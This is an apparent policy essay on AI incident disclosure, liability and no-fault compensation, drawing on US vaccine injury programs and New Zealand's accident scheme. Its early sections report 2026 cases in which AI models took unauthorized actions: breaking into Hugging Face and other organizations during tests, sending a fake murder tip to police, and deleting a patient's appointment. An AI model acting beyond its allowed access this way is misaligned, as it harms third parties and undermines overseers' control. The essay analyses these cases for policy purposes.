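OpenAI disclosed its models' role in July, after Hugging Face had detected the attack and called the police. OpenAI may have expected the investigators to identify its models eventually, in which case silence would have gained it little. In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders understand the attack and judge what current models can do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company works in the same industry and gains from OpenAI's cooperation, so it had more reason for goodwill than someone like Ruth would.

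The law did not compel the disclosure, Booth reports, because the state reporting laws apply only to much more serious incidents.

When Anthropic published its July report, neither of the two affected organizations it had reached had noticed the break-in, and it was still trying to contact the third. The chance that someone would trace an unreported harm to the developer (t in the earlier formula) was probably low, so detection by victims cannot explain why Anthropic reported the cases. Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search for the same kind of failure. This is the benefit to others that the reporting company does not capture.

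Outsiders with access to the models or the records prompted other disclosures. The UK institute published its own findings, and Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. Under their agreement, Anthropic's employees may give METR confidential information. Such access can reveal incidents even when there is no claimant or the victim can't trace the harm.

Company policy is becoming a fourth reason for disclosure. OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident. The company is supposed to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Employees whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leaders. But Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take a slower track, and that legal obligations can delay publication. There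 are good reasons for the delays, such as giving a victim time to repair its systems, but these are also the cases in which liability matters most.

The companies also have political reasons to disclose. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that voluntary disclosure could inform shared standards and regulation, and that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to grow at top speed. Anthropic cites its incidents to argue for a coordinated slowdown. A developer that opposes regulation would gain less from publishing similar failures.

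Liability may still affect what developers disclose. These incidents caused limited harm, so the companies probably risked much less in damages than the $100 million claim against the developer in the invented example. A modest gain in reputation could outweigh a small expected payment. A company whose agent had killed someone might behave differently. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that developers found but did not disclose. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while" before the Hugging Face attack.

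### What happened after the disclosures

Anthropic reduced its testing because of the incidents. On July 23, a week before it published its first report, it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. Its pauses included outside evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that in October the company turned off live internet access for internal tests. Most of these incidents happened because of a test, whereas the invented example assumed that testing prevents harm. A legislature would therefore have to decide whether a no-fault scheme covers people injured during testing. If it doesn't, developers would face ordinary lawsuits for harm from tests but none for harm after release, which would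 give them a reason to test less.

The federal government responded on October 9, the day of Anthropic's third report. Eastland reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called disclosure a national security obligation and warned it would not tolerate delays. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

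The statement's legal force is uncertain. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the group's vice chairs, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

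The task force has raised F, the penalty for silence in the earlier formula, by an unknown amount. It has not reduced L, what the developer pays if it reports, because a developer that obeys the order still faces any lawsuits its report makes possible.

Other authorities have begun to use their existing powers. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation began in the summer, and it is unclear whether the companies' disclosures prompted it. But when a company describes an incident publicly, the agency can see which documents to request. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI already cite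 the company's admissions.

Less was disclosed about compensation. Anthropic's July report describes working with two of the affected organizations to repair the damage but mentions no payments. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials met representatives of the company. There may also be private settlements, which companies often keep confidential. Judging by the known effects, a no-fault scheme limited to bodily injury would have paid nothing for any of the break-ins, the false tip or the visa forms.

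### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but, as signed, does not take effect until January 2027.

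Booth summarizes California's law and New York's RAISE Act as covering only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. But California's law also covers some less deadly events, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that companies will report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

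California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot get them through a records request. This is weaker than a reporting protection because it restricts only what the state releases. An injured person can still demand the developer's own copy, or the logs behind it, in discovery. The developer therefore has much less assurance against its report being used in court than against its being published in the press.

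The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

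The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. As in California, the regulator's confidentiality rules do not determine whether a court can order the company to hand over its files, though European claimants usually have narrower rights to demand documents than American ones.

The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers must comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. If California's duty disappeared, the White House's demand for immediate disclosure would apply to far more incidents, but it would be less clear who must report what, by when, and what the penalty is for failing to report.

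### Learning from reports and punishing people for them

The White House wants early warnings from developers and also threatens those who respond badly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain why this combination is difficult. They compared reporting systems in nine industries where safety is critical, including aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and healthcare, and sorted the design choices into seven groups:

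- the goal of the system
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the incidents concern safety, rights or security
- whether reports cover only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report.

A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. A system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies accountable for harm, but few do both. A voluntary system won't work if companies expect to be fined for what they report. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing information and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit.

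Under this framework, the 2026 arrangements are muddled. California requires companies to file reports with an emergency agency, and the attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntarily, which helps others learn, but prosecutors and plaintiffs can also read what they publish. Emil Michael's planned system could be a confidential channel for learning, unless the administration uses the reports to decide whom to punish.

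Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because different groups see different incidents. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers. One study estimated that the regulator's systems together captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. In a study of an emergency room, healthcare workers identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found some that the workers had not reported.

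A no-fault fund would add injured people to the sources of disclosure, which would help with harms that victims can see. It would have added little in 2026, because the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, the tip to the police was in a spam folder, and most of the six OpenAI incidents had no victim. Only the developers, or an outside evaluator with access to their logs, could have found these cases. The staff of a fund meant to uncover dangerous model behavior would need similar access.

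### When research becomes evidence

AI companies published these disclosures despite legal risk. The best-documented allegation that legal risk suppressed research concerns a social media company, Meta. In 2020 Meta ran a study, Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Reuters reported in November 2025 that US school districts suing Meta accuse it of abandoning the research and hiding the results. Meta's spokesman replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that Meta had worked for years to make its products safer.

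Project Mercury alone doesn't establish that fear of lawsuits was the motive. A company can also stop unwelcome research to protect its reputation or sales, and people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. A separate case, in which the District of Columbia's attorney general sued Meta over harm to young users, bears more directly on liability. The attorney general sought communications between Meta's lawyers and its researchers, which are normally confidential. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ordered Meta to hand some of them over, under an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Williams found that the lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers, to limit the company's liability.

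Meta called the discussions with its lawyers routine and appropriate, and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. It is still stronger evidence than the previous section's theory, because a judge examined the lawyers' advice and connected it with liability.

If lawsuits had been completely barred, the lawyers would have had no reason to give such advice, but there also would have been none of the discovery that the school districts' allegations and the District's ruling relied on. Even an administrator with the power to demand the research would have needed some reason to suspect that it existed.

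AI companies publish safety research that plaintiffs can use without discovery. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. They argue, based partly on OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, that the company loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers and regulators need figures like this to judge the scale of the problem, but plaintiffs in a negligence case can also use them to help show that the company could foresee a death.

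## The US vaccine injury programs

Vaccine makers in the United States have operated under a no-fault scheme since October 1988. It pays injured people from a flat levy and restricts lawsuits against the makers. Congress removed much of the threat of lawsuits and relied instead on licensing, compulsory reporting and public monitoring. H.-C. Tran's proposal for a state-backed AI fund borrows from this scheme. A second program, used for Covid-19 vaccines, restricts lawsuits even more and pays far fewer people.

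### Why Congress limited lawsuits

In the 1970s and 1980s many parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) for their children's disabilities. They filed only nine product liability suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short.

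Many people with genuine vaccine injuries also found it too expensive and difficult to get compensation through lawsuits. Meanwhile, some parents were refusing vaccines. Routine vaccination had reduced US deaths from pertussis (whooping cough) from more than 4,000 a year, most of them among infants, to about 12.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 to keep vaccine makers in the market and to make it easier for injured people to get compensation. The Act created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which now covers 16 vaccines.

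### How a claim works

Hannah Bruesewitz was about six months old when her pediatrician gave her a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 over the next month. Doctors eventually diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay.

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a vaccine maker must first apply to the program by filing a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. Hannah's parents did so in April 1995. The Secretary of Health and Human Services is the opposing party in these cases, so Lederle did not have to defend itself. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides each petition. The law allows only eight special masters nationwide.

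The special master first consults the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they should appear. If a listed injury appeared in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner must show that the vaccine probably caused it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), this requires a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The petitioner doesn't need to prove in either case that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

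Successful petitioners receive money for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The estate receives a fixed $250,000 for a death. The program cannot award punitive damages, which courts use to punish serious misconduct. It pays the petitioner's lawyers separately, often even when the claim fails, and they may not charge their clients anything more.

Petitioners who accept the special master's award give up the right to sue the maker. They can instead reject it and go to court, or withdraw the petition if they have waited 240 days without a decision. The government told the Supreme Court that 99.8% of successful petitioners had accepted their awards. The Bruesewitzes had no award to accept, because the special master denied their claim in December 2002, more than seven years after they filed it. The program still paid $126,800 for their lawyers and costs, and they sued in 2005.

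Congress intended special masters to decide most petitions within 240 days. They now take two to three years on average, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the program. By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions. Of the 26,670 that had reached a decision or settlement, 13,310 led to compensation. The fund had spent about $5.7 billion, including roughly $650 million on lawyers' fees and costs.

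Makers distributed about 5.65 billion vaccine doses between 2006 and 2024, and 11,050 of the people who filed petitions in that period received compensation. HRSA describes this as approximately one person compensated per million doses, although its own totals work out to almost two.

### Who pays

A flat federal excise tax of 75 cents on each dose funds the awards. Two companies that sell the same number of doses of a vaccine therefore pay the same tax, even if one company's product injures ten times as many people.

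The makers may not bear even this cost. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *Bruesewitz* that the price of a vaccine includes the tax, so makers lose money only if the higher price reduces their sales, and she saw no evidence that it did.

Some of the information needed for an experience-rated levy already exists. The U.S. Code requires clinicians to record the maker and lot number of every covered vaccine they give, which should usually make it possible to trace an injury to a maker. But HRSA groups the doses by type of vaccine to keep each maker's figures confidential, so the public cannot compare the makers' records.

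Claims would also be an unreliable basis for setting each maker's levy. About 60% of compensated petitions end in settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling doubtful claims is generous to petitioners, but it makes the fund's payments a poor measure of how dangerous each product is. The Table also includes shoulder injuries from the injection itself, which depend more on the person giving it than on the maker.

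### What replaced the threat of lawsuits

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. The license specifies how to make the vaccine and which warnings to include, and the maker ordinarily needs permission to change either. More than 90 FDA regulations cover manufacturing, down to the plumbing and ventilation in each factory. The FDA can revoke the license of a vaccine it finds unsafe.

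Makers must also keep records and report the complete results of certain safety tests and who conducted them. A responsible company official must certify that each report is true and complete. The U.S. Code's *Manufacturer recordkeeping and reporting* sets out sanctions for a maker that intentionally destroys, alters, falsifies or conceals the required records. An AI developer that deleted an unwelcome test result would usually face no equivalent rule unless a lawsuit or investigation was already likely.

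Makers and clinicians must report an injury listed in the Table to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) if it occurs within seven days of vaccination, or within a longer period where the Table specifies one. Patients and their families can also report. VAERS depends on somebody noticing an illness and suspecting the vaccine. Its reports can draw attention to a problem, but they can't establish how often it occurs or whether the vaccine caused it.

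The Vaccine Safety Datalink helps answer those questions. It uses medical records from large healthcare organizations, so researchers can compare people who recently received a vaccine with people who didn't, whether or not anyone suspected a connection.

Doctors who see injured patients can report the injuries, so this system does not depend on vaccine makers to disclose them voluntarily. Doctors also have less to fear from reporting than they would under ordinary liability, because the Act protects those who give vaccines as well as those who make them.

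### Protection that depends on disclosure

The Act protects a vaccine maker from claims over "side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper directions and warnings. Someone who has been through the program can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning.

A vaccine maker that followed the FDA's rules is presumed to have given proper warnings. The injured person can defeat this presumption by showing that the maker defrauded the FDA to get approval, or was guilty of "intentional and wrongful withholding of information" about safety or effectiveness. Clear and convincing evidence that the maker was careless also defeats it. Following the rules normally protects a maker from punitive damages too, but not if the fraud or withholding was connected with the injury.

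These rules give makers a reason to disclose what they know. A maker owes little or nothing for an unavoidable side effect that it disclosed (a low L), but may owe ordinary and punitive damages for one that it concealed (an additional F). To keep this protection, a maker must continue to disclose what it finds after approval.

Enforcement is the weak point, because a lawsuit may be unlikely to expose concealment, however large the penalty is. An injured person has to go through the program first, and it does not offer the discovery that a court does. Almost everyone who wins there then gives up the right to sue, so the people most likely to reach a court are those whose claims failed, often because they could not prove that the vaccine injured them.

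Like any penalty for failing to disclose, the rule also doesn't apply to a company that never studies a possible side effect, so the FDA has to require testing.

Even proving concealment does not restore all of the injured person's rights, because it mainly reopens the question of whether the warnings were adequate. Representative Mark Green's *VITAL Act of 2024* would have gone further by removing the existing bar on lawsuits against a maker if the Secretary of Health and Human Services found, after a hearing, that someone had made a fraudulent material statement. This would have given the job of proving fraud to an official who can demand records, but it would also have let a politician decide whether a company kept its immunity.

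### Who makes vaccines safer?

The Bruesewitzes argued in court that Lederle's DTP vaccine had a defective design and that the company should have sold a safer one. By then Wyeth had bought Lederle and stopped making the vaccine. The case reached the Supreme Court, which had to decide whether the Act allowed any claims about a vaccine's design.

In February 2011 the Court ruled by six votes to two that it did not. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied mainly on the wording of the Act. He reasoned that a company could avoid almost any side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so "unavoidable" must mean unavoidable for the particular design the maker used. The law usually recognizes three kinds of product defect: bad manufacture, inadequate warnings and bad design. Congress had mentioned only the first two, and Scalia took the omission of the third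 to be deliberate.

Scalia also regarded the Act as a bargain, in which vaccine makers pay for a compensation program from their sales and in exchange avoid expensive lawsuits. He reasoned that claims of defective design are among the hardest product claims to judge, and that makers would have had little reason to return to the market if Congress had taxed them and left those claims in place. Federal agencies already had the job of promoting better vaccines, and Congress could sensibly prefer their judgment to a jury's. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but found the Act's wording less clear. He gave more weight to the government's experts, who feared that design lawsuits would drive makers out of the market again.

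Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, instead read the same sentence to mean that a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would prevent it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. Under her reading, a maker that wanted protection would have to prove this in each case.

Sotomayor's larger objection was that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum", because nobody else would make companies improve their vaccines. The FDA decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but does not consider whether the maker could reasonably have designed a better one. It waits for companies to submit products and cannot revoke a license just because science has advanced. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compares vaccines already on sale, but cannot order a company to develop another. Competition adds little pressure, because most routine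 childhood vaccines have only one or two makers.

She also valued lawsuits, especially discovery, as a source of information. In an earlier case the Court had said that lawsuits can uncover unknown drug hazards and encourage prompt disclosure. She doubted that design claims would bankrupt the industry, since decades of such claims over prescription drugs had not caused shortages. Scalia answered that her doubts about the agencies were "probably questionable, but surely beside the point". The majority was deciding what Congress had done, so it did not need to show that the agencies would produce safer vaccines than lawsuits.

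The later history of DTP doesn't settle the argument. Makers replaced DTP, which had caused the wave of lawsuits, with DTaP, a newer vaccine against the same three diseases. HRSA's figures show that they distributed about 130 million doses of DTaP in the United States between 2006 and 2024, and no DTP. But they switched before the 2011 ruling, when they could not be certain that the Act protected them from claims about design.

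### The RotaShield withdrawal

RotaShield, a vaccine that Wyeth sold in the late 1990s, is a better test of whether public monitoring can find a hazard. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. In rare cases it caused intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. This can be fatal without treatment.

There was a hint of the problem before the vaccine went on sale. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* reports five cases of intussusception among 10,054 doses in trials, a rate not statistically higher than among infants given a placebo. The trials were too small to settle the matter. Later studies estimated one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, so trials of that size could expect one or two extra cases at most.

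The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and experts recommended watching for it. VAERS had a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

The FDA licensed RotaShield on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, out of about 1.5 million doses given (CDC press release). Some infants develop the condition without any vaccine, so 15 cases might have been no more than normal. The CDC nevertheless advised doctors on July 16 to suspend use of the vaccine until November, while it collected more data (*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). The delay carried little risk because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

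The CDC then ran two large investigations with the FDA and state and local health departments, as it explains in *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. One covered several states, and the other studied children enrolled in large managed care organizations. Both supported the link. On October 15, with 101 cases of intussusception confirmed, Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in consultation with the FDA (*The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*). The company asked for the immediate return of all doses. A week later, the CDC's advisory committee voted to stop recommending the vaccine.

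The vaccine was suspended ten and a half months after it was licensed and withdrawn three months later. The official response began with reports to VAERS and did not need a lawsuit. Wyeth may have filed some of those reports itself, since manufacturers must also report, but the government's investigations supplied the decisive evidence.

The increase from 15 reports to 101 confirmed cases is less reassuring. Few doctors would have given RotaShield after July 16, and the risk was highest in the two weeks after a dose, so most of the additional cases had probably happened before the suspension, but nobody had reported them to VAERS by early July. The reporting system worked because a few reports were enough to start an investigation, and researchers could then search medical records for the rest.

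The injury from RotaShield was also relatively easy to detect, because it appeared quickly, it usually sent the child to a hospital, and doctors had been told to expect it. A harm that took years to develop or resembled a common illness would be harder to detect. An AI agent's victims may have no one like a pediatrician who knows both what happened to them and which product was involved.

The episode supports Scalia's view in *Bruesewitz* that agencies can remove a dangerous vaccine without a jury. It does less to answer Sotomayor's question of who would make the next one safer. New rotavirus vaccines were licensed only after years of further research, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. They came from Merck and GSK, not Wyeth.

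RotaShield's publicized failure did improve testing, because regulators and competitors learned from it how large a trial they needed. Merck and GSK put their vaccines through large safety trials designed to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, as *Childhood Intussusception* explains. The companies also had commercial reasons to run these trials, since few doctors would have trusted a new rotavirus vaccine without one. Studies after licensing still found a risk in some countries, but it was one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, about a tenth of RotaShield's.

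### The program for Covid-19 vaccines

Claims for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), not the VICP. The CICP covers vaccines, drugs and other products used in declared public health emergencies. While an emergency declaration under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act is in effect, the CICP is the only remedy for injuries from the products it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). With certain exceptions, makers are immune from all claims for loss, including claims about design. An injured person cannot reject the program's decision and sue in the ordinary way.

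HRSA decides these claims itself, without special masters. People must file within one year of receiving the vaccine and document that it directly caused a serious physical injury or death, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Someone whose symptoms develop slowly, or whose doctor takes a year to connect them with the vaccine, can miss the deadline before learning that they have a claim.

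The two programs have very different results:

| | VICP (to August 1, 2026) | CICP (to June 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | After going through the program, on limited grounds | Almost none |
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | HRSA |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims that qualified for compensation | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |

The percentages don't measure how fairly each program treats similar claims, because many more of the CICP's applicants may have had illnesses that no vaccine caused. But most of the CICP's denials had little to do with medical evidence. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the program had decided 7,407 Covid-19 claims and found 109 eligible. About three quarters of the denials were because the applicant had missed the deadline (2,633) or had not supplied the medical records (2,944).

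People who qualify may still receive little or no money. HRSA had paid only 60 of the 109 eligible Covid-19 claims by June 2026, and four people had no expenses that the program covers. Awards for earlier emergencies included $30.93 to a person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a 2009 swine flu vaccine (HRSA (2025)).

The CICP also produces little information about individual products. Applicants do not have to name the vaccine's maker or brand, and HRSA does not keep aggregate data by maker. When the program rejects a claim for lateness, it does not have to determine whether the vaccine caused the injury. Regulators can still learn about hazards from VAERS and medical records, but they learn less from the CICP than they could.

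For a maker, the programs differ mainly in the remaining risk of a jury trial. A maker that hides a side effect might eventually face a jury under the VICP. This is very unlikely under the CICP, so almost all the pressure to disclose has to come from regulators, doctors and customers. Congress accepted this to get products quickly in an emergency.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CICP has reduced its backlog but still finds few claims eligible. By June 2024, it had decided 3,483 of the 13,824 claims it had ever received and found 92 eligible, according to GAO's *COVID-19*. Over the next two years, it decided about 4,500 more and found only 57 of those eligible. In June 2026, 6,756 claims were still pending.

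People filed about 1,300 VICP petitions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, 62% more than ten years earlier, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending when the year ended. Congress could let the Court of Federal Claims appoint more special masters. It could also move Covid-19 claims into the VICP, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this would require legislation and new regulations, and would add thousands of cases. The VICP also cannot pay for injuries from a new vaccine until Congress applies the 75-cent tax to that vaccine.

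The Secretary of Health and Human Services can change the Injury Table without Congress. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime critic of vaccines, and journalists have speculated that he might add autism or encephalopathy, a disorder of the brain. Special masters had rejected the alleged link between vaccines and autism in every autism case they had decided by 2011. If Kennedy added autism, opponents could challenge the decision in court.

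The Table has already changed with the politics of the administration. The government added shoulder injuries in 2017, published a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and then rescinded it. Adding an injury could greatly increase claims on the fund, but each maker would keep paying 75 cents a dose unless Congress raised the tax. A listing might still hurt makers, because parents could take it as official confirmation that vaccines cause the condition.

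In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a plan for more research and reporting on vaccine injuries. The plan includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system, and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments could reduce the kind of underreporting seen with RotaShield, since filling in a report takes a doctor's time and mostly benefits other doctors' patients. They could also encourage doctors to report illnesses they don't seriously suspect a vaccine caused. Investigators would then need to check more reports against medical records, as the CDC did with the first 15 RotaShield reports in 1999.

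## New Zealand's accident compensation scheme

New Zealand restricts lawsuits over nearly every accidental injury, including those at work, on the road, at home and in hospitals, while the US vaccine programs restrict them for only a small group of products. New Zealand's hospitals offer the closest comparison with AI developers, because Parliament changed the hospitals' incentives in two steps. From 1974 injured patients could no longer sue for compensation, but many of them later had to prove that a doctor or nurse had made an error before the scheme would pay. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2005.

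### A scheme for all accidents

In 1967 a Royal Commission chaired by the judge Owen Woodhouse recommended replacing personal injury lawsuits with a public scheme. The commission thought insurance had turned fault into a legal fiction. A careless driver's insurer paid the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit did little to make the driver careful. The Actuaries Institute quotes Woodhouse ranking prevention first among the scheme's aims, ahead of rehabilitation and compensation.

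The scheme began in 1974. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, runs it and accepted more than two million claims in 2025, according to ACC's *Injuries in New Zealand report acts as call to action*. Its funding comes from general taxation and from levies on workers, employers, vehicle registrations and motor fuel, as ACC's *Supporting Patient Safety* (2018) explains.

Hospitals and doctors do not fund the payments to patients they injure. According to ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025* (2025), levies on earners pay for injured earners, and the government pays for everyone else. An employer's levy can rise with its workers' claims, but a hospital that injures many patients pays no more than one that injures few, so the scheme affects hospitals much as a flat levy would.

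Connell (2019), in *Community insurance versus compulsory insurance*, describes the scheme's history as a struggle over whether its purpose is for the community to take responsibility for its injured members or to provide insurance that the law makes people buy. The second view fits better with charging more for dangerous activities, as a private insurer would.

In exchange for cover, people lose the right to sue for compensatory damages, a trade often called a "social contract" (Duncan Cotterill, *Managing legal risk beyond ACC*). An injured person can still seek exemplary (punitive) damages. According to Bismark and Paterson (2006), in *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand*, lawsuits are possible only in rare cases of reckless conduct. A hospital's record of a danger it ignored could help such a claimant, but these cases are too rare to give most hospitals much reason to avoid keeping records.

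### From injury to payment

Suppose a carpenter has a hip replacement in a public hospital and the wound becomes infected. He sees a doctor, who helps him fill in a claim form, and a health professional completes a second form with the clinical details. With his consent, ACC may ask the people who treated him for more information.

ACC's staff then decide whether the patient has a physical injury, whether the treatment caused it, and whether the injury was a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment. A surgical cut is a necessary part of an operation, and hair loss is an ordinary consequence of chemotherapy, so ACC covers neither. It often covers infected wounds, and in the year to June 2017 it accepted 1,689 claims for infections after surgery in public hospitals and the main private ones.

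Nobody has to decide whether the surgeon was careless, although evidence that the surgeon should have chosen another treatment can help establish the cause. If ACC accepts the claim, it pays toward the carpenter's treatment and, while he can't work, pays him up to 80% of his earnings, subject to a maximum. He may also get help at home, and a lump sum if the damage is permanent.

Bismark and Paterson found that ACC settled simple claims within weeks and decided all claims within nine months, much faster than the main US vaccine program. Administration took up about 10% of spending, compared with 50–60% under a typical malpractice system. The average payment was below US$30,000, much less than American patients receive when they win. New Zealand's public health system already covers much of what an American plaintiff would claim for.

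Causation remains a common reason for refusal. ACC accepts 99% of claims overall, according to the Actuaries Institute, but only about three quarters of claims for medical injuries. Of the medical claims ACC refused in the year to June 2017, it refused 61% because it found no injury caused by the treatment. It is often hard to tell what a treatment did to a patient who was already ill. An AI fund would face a similar problem whenever an agent's action was one of several possible causes of a loss.

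Ruth, the patient whose appointment an AI agent deleted, might be refused compensation even though she lost an eye. The scheme covers a failure to treat only if the failure came from a registered health professional, and the clinic's staff did not cancel her appointment. It also doesn't cover an underlying disease unless treatment made it significantly worse, and a tumor destroyed Ruth's sight. But if the scheme didn't cover her injury, the bar on suing wouldn't apply, and she could take the developer to court.

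Every medical injury claim reaches the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) with the help of a health professional, who also tells ACC where the injury happened. That professional may be the surgeon who caused the injury, or a colleague. ACC therefore learns about medical injuries only if the medical profession cooperates, and before 2005 doctors had a good reason not to cooperate.

### The 2005 reform

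From 1992 to 2005, an injured patient had to show either "medical error" or "medical mishap" to get compensation. An error was a failure to meet the standard of care and skill that people could reasonably expect, much the same as negligence. A mishap was a rare and severe outcome of proper treatment. A patient whose injury was common or moderate therefore had to prove that somebody had made a mistake.

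ACC reported every finding of error to the Medical Council, which registers doctors and reviews their competence. The law had removed the threat of damages, but a doctor who helped a patient prove error was still helping to build a disciplinary case, possibly against himself. Some doctors stayed out of the claims process because they feared punishment and damage to their reputations, and some patients stayed out too.

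The old error test also limited what ACC could learn, because it directed attention to individuals instead of failures in the way hospitals worked. *New Zealand's no-fault approach to medical injury cases*, a summary of work by Fitzjohn and Studdert, argues that a no-fault scheme can reveal the root causes of injuries because it covers many kinds of injury and avoids a punitive atmosphere that discourages openness.

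Fear among doctors explains only part of the low number of claims. Scoop's *Kiwis reluctant to claim compensation* reports that some patients preferred an apology, an explanation or an assurance of safer care for others, and that the payments were modest.

In March 2004 the government announced that it would replace both tests with a single category, "treatment injury". In the announcement, preserved in the ODG archive, it put the existing cost at about NZ$47 million a year and the extra cost at NZ$8.69 million. The New Zealand Medical Association supported the change. In *NZMA Welcomes Medical Misadventure Changes* (2004), the association's chairman, Tricia Briscoe, said patients would get their entitlements and treatment faster.

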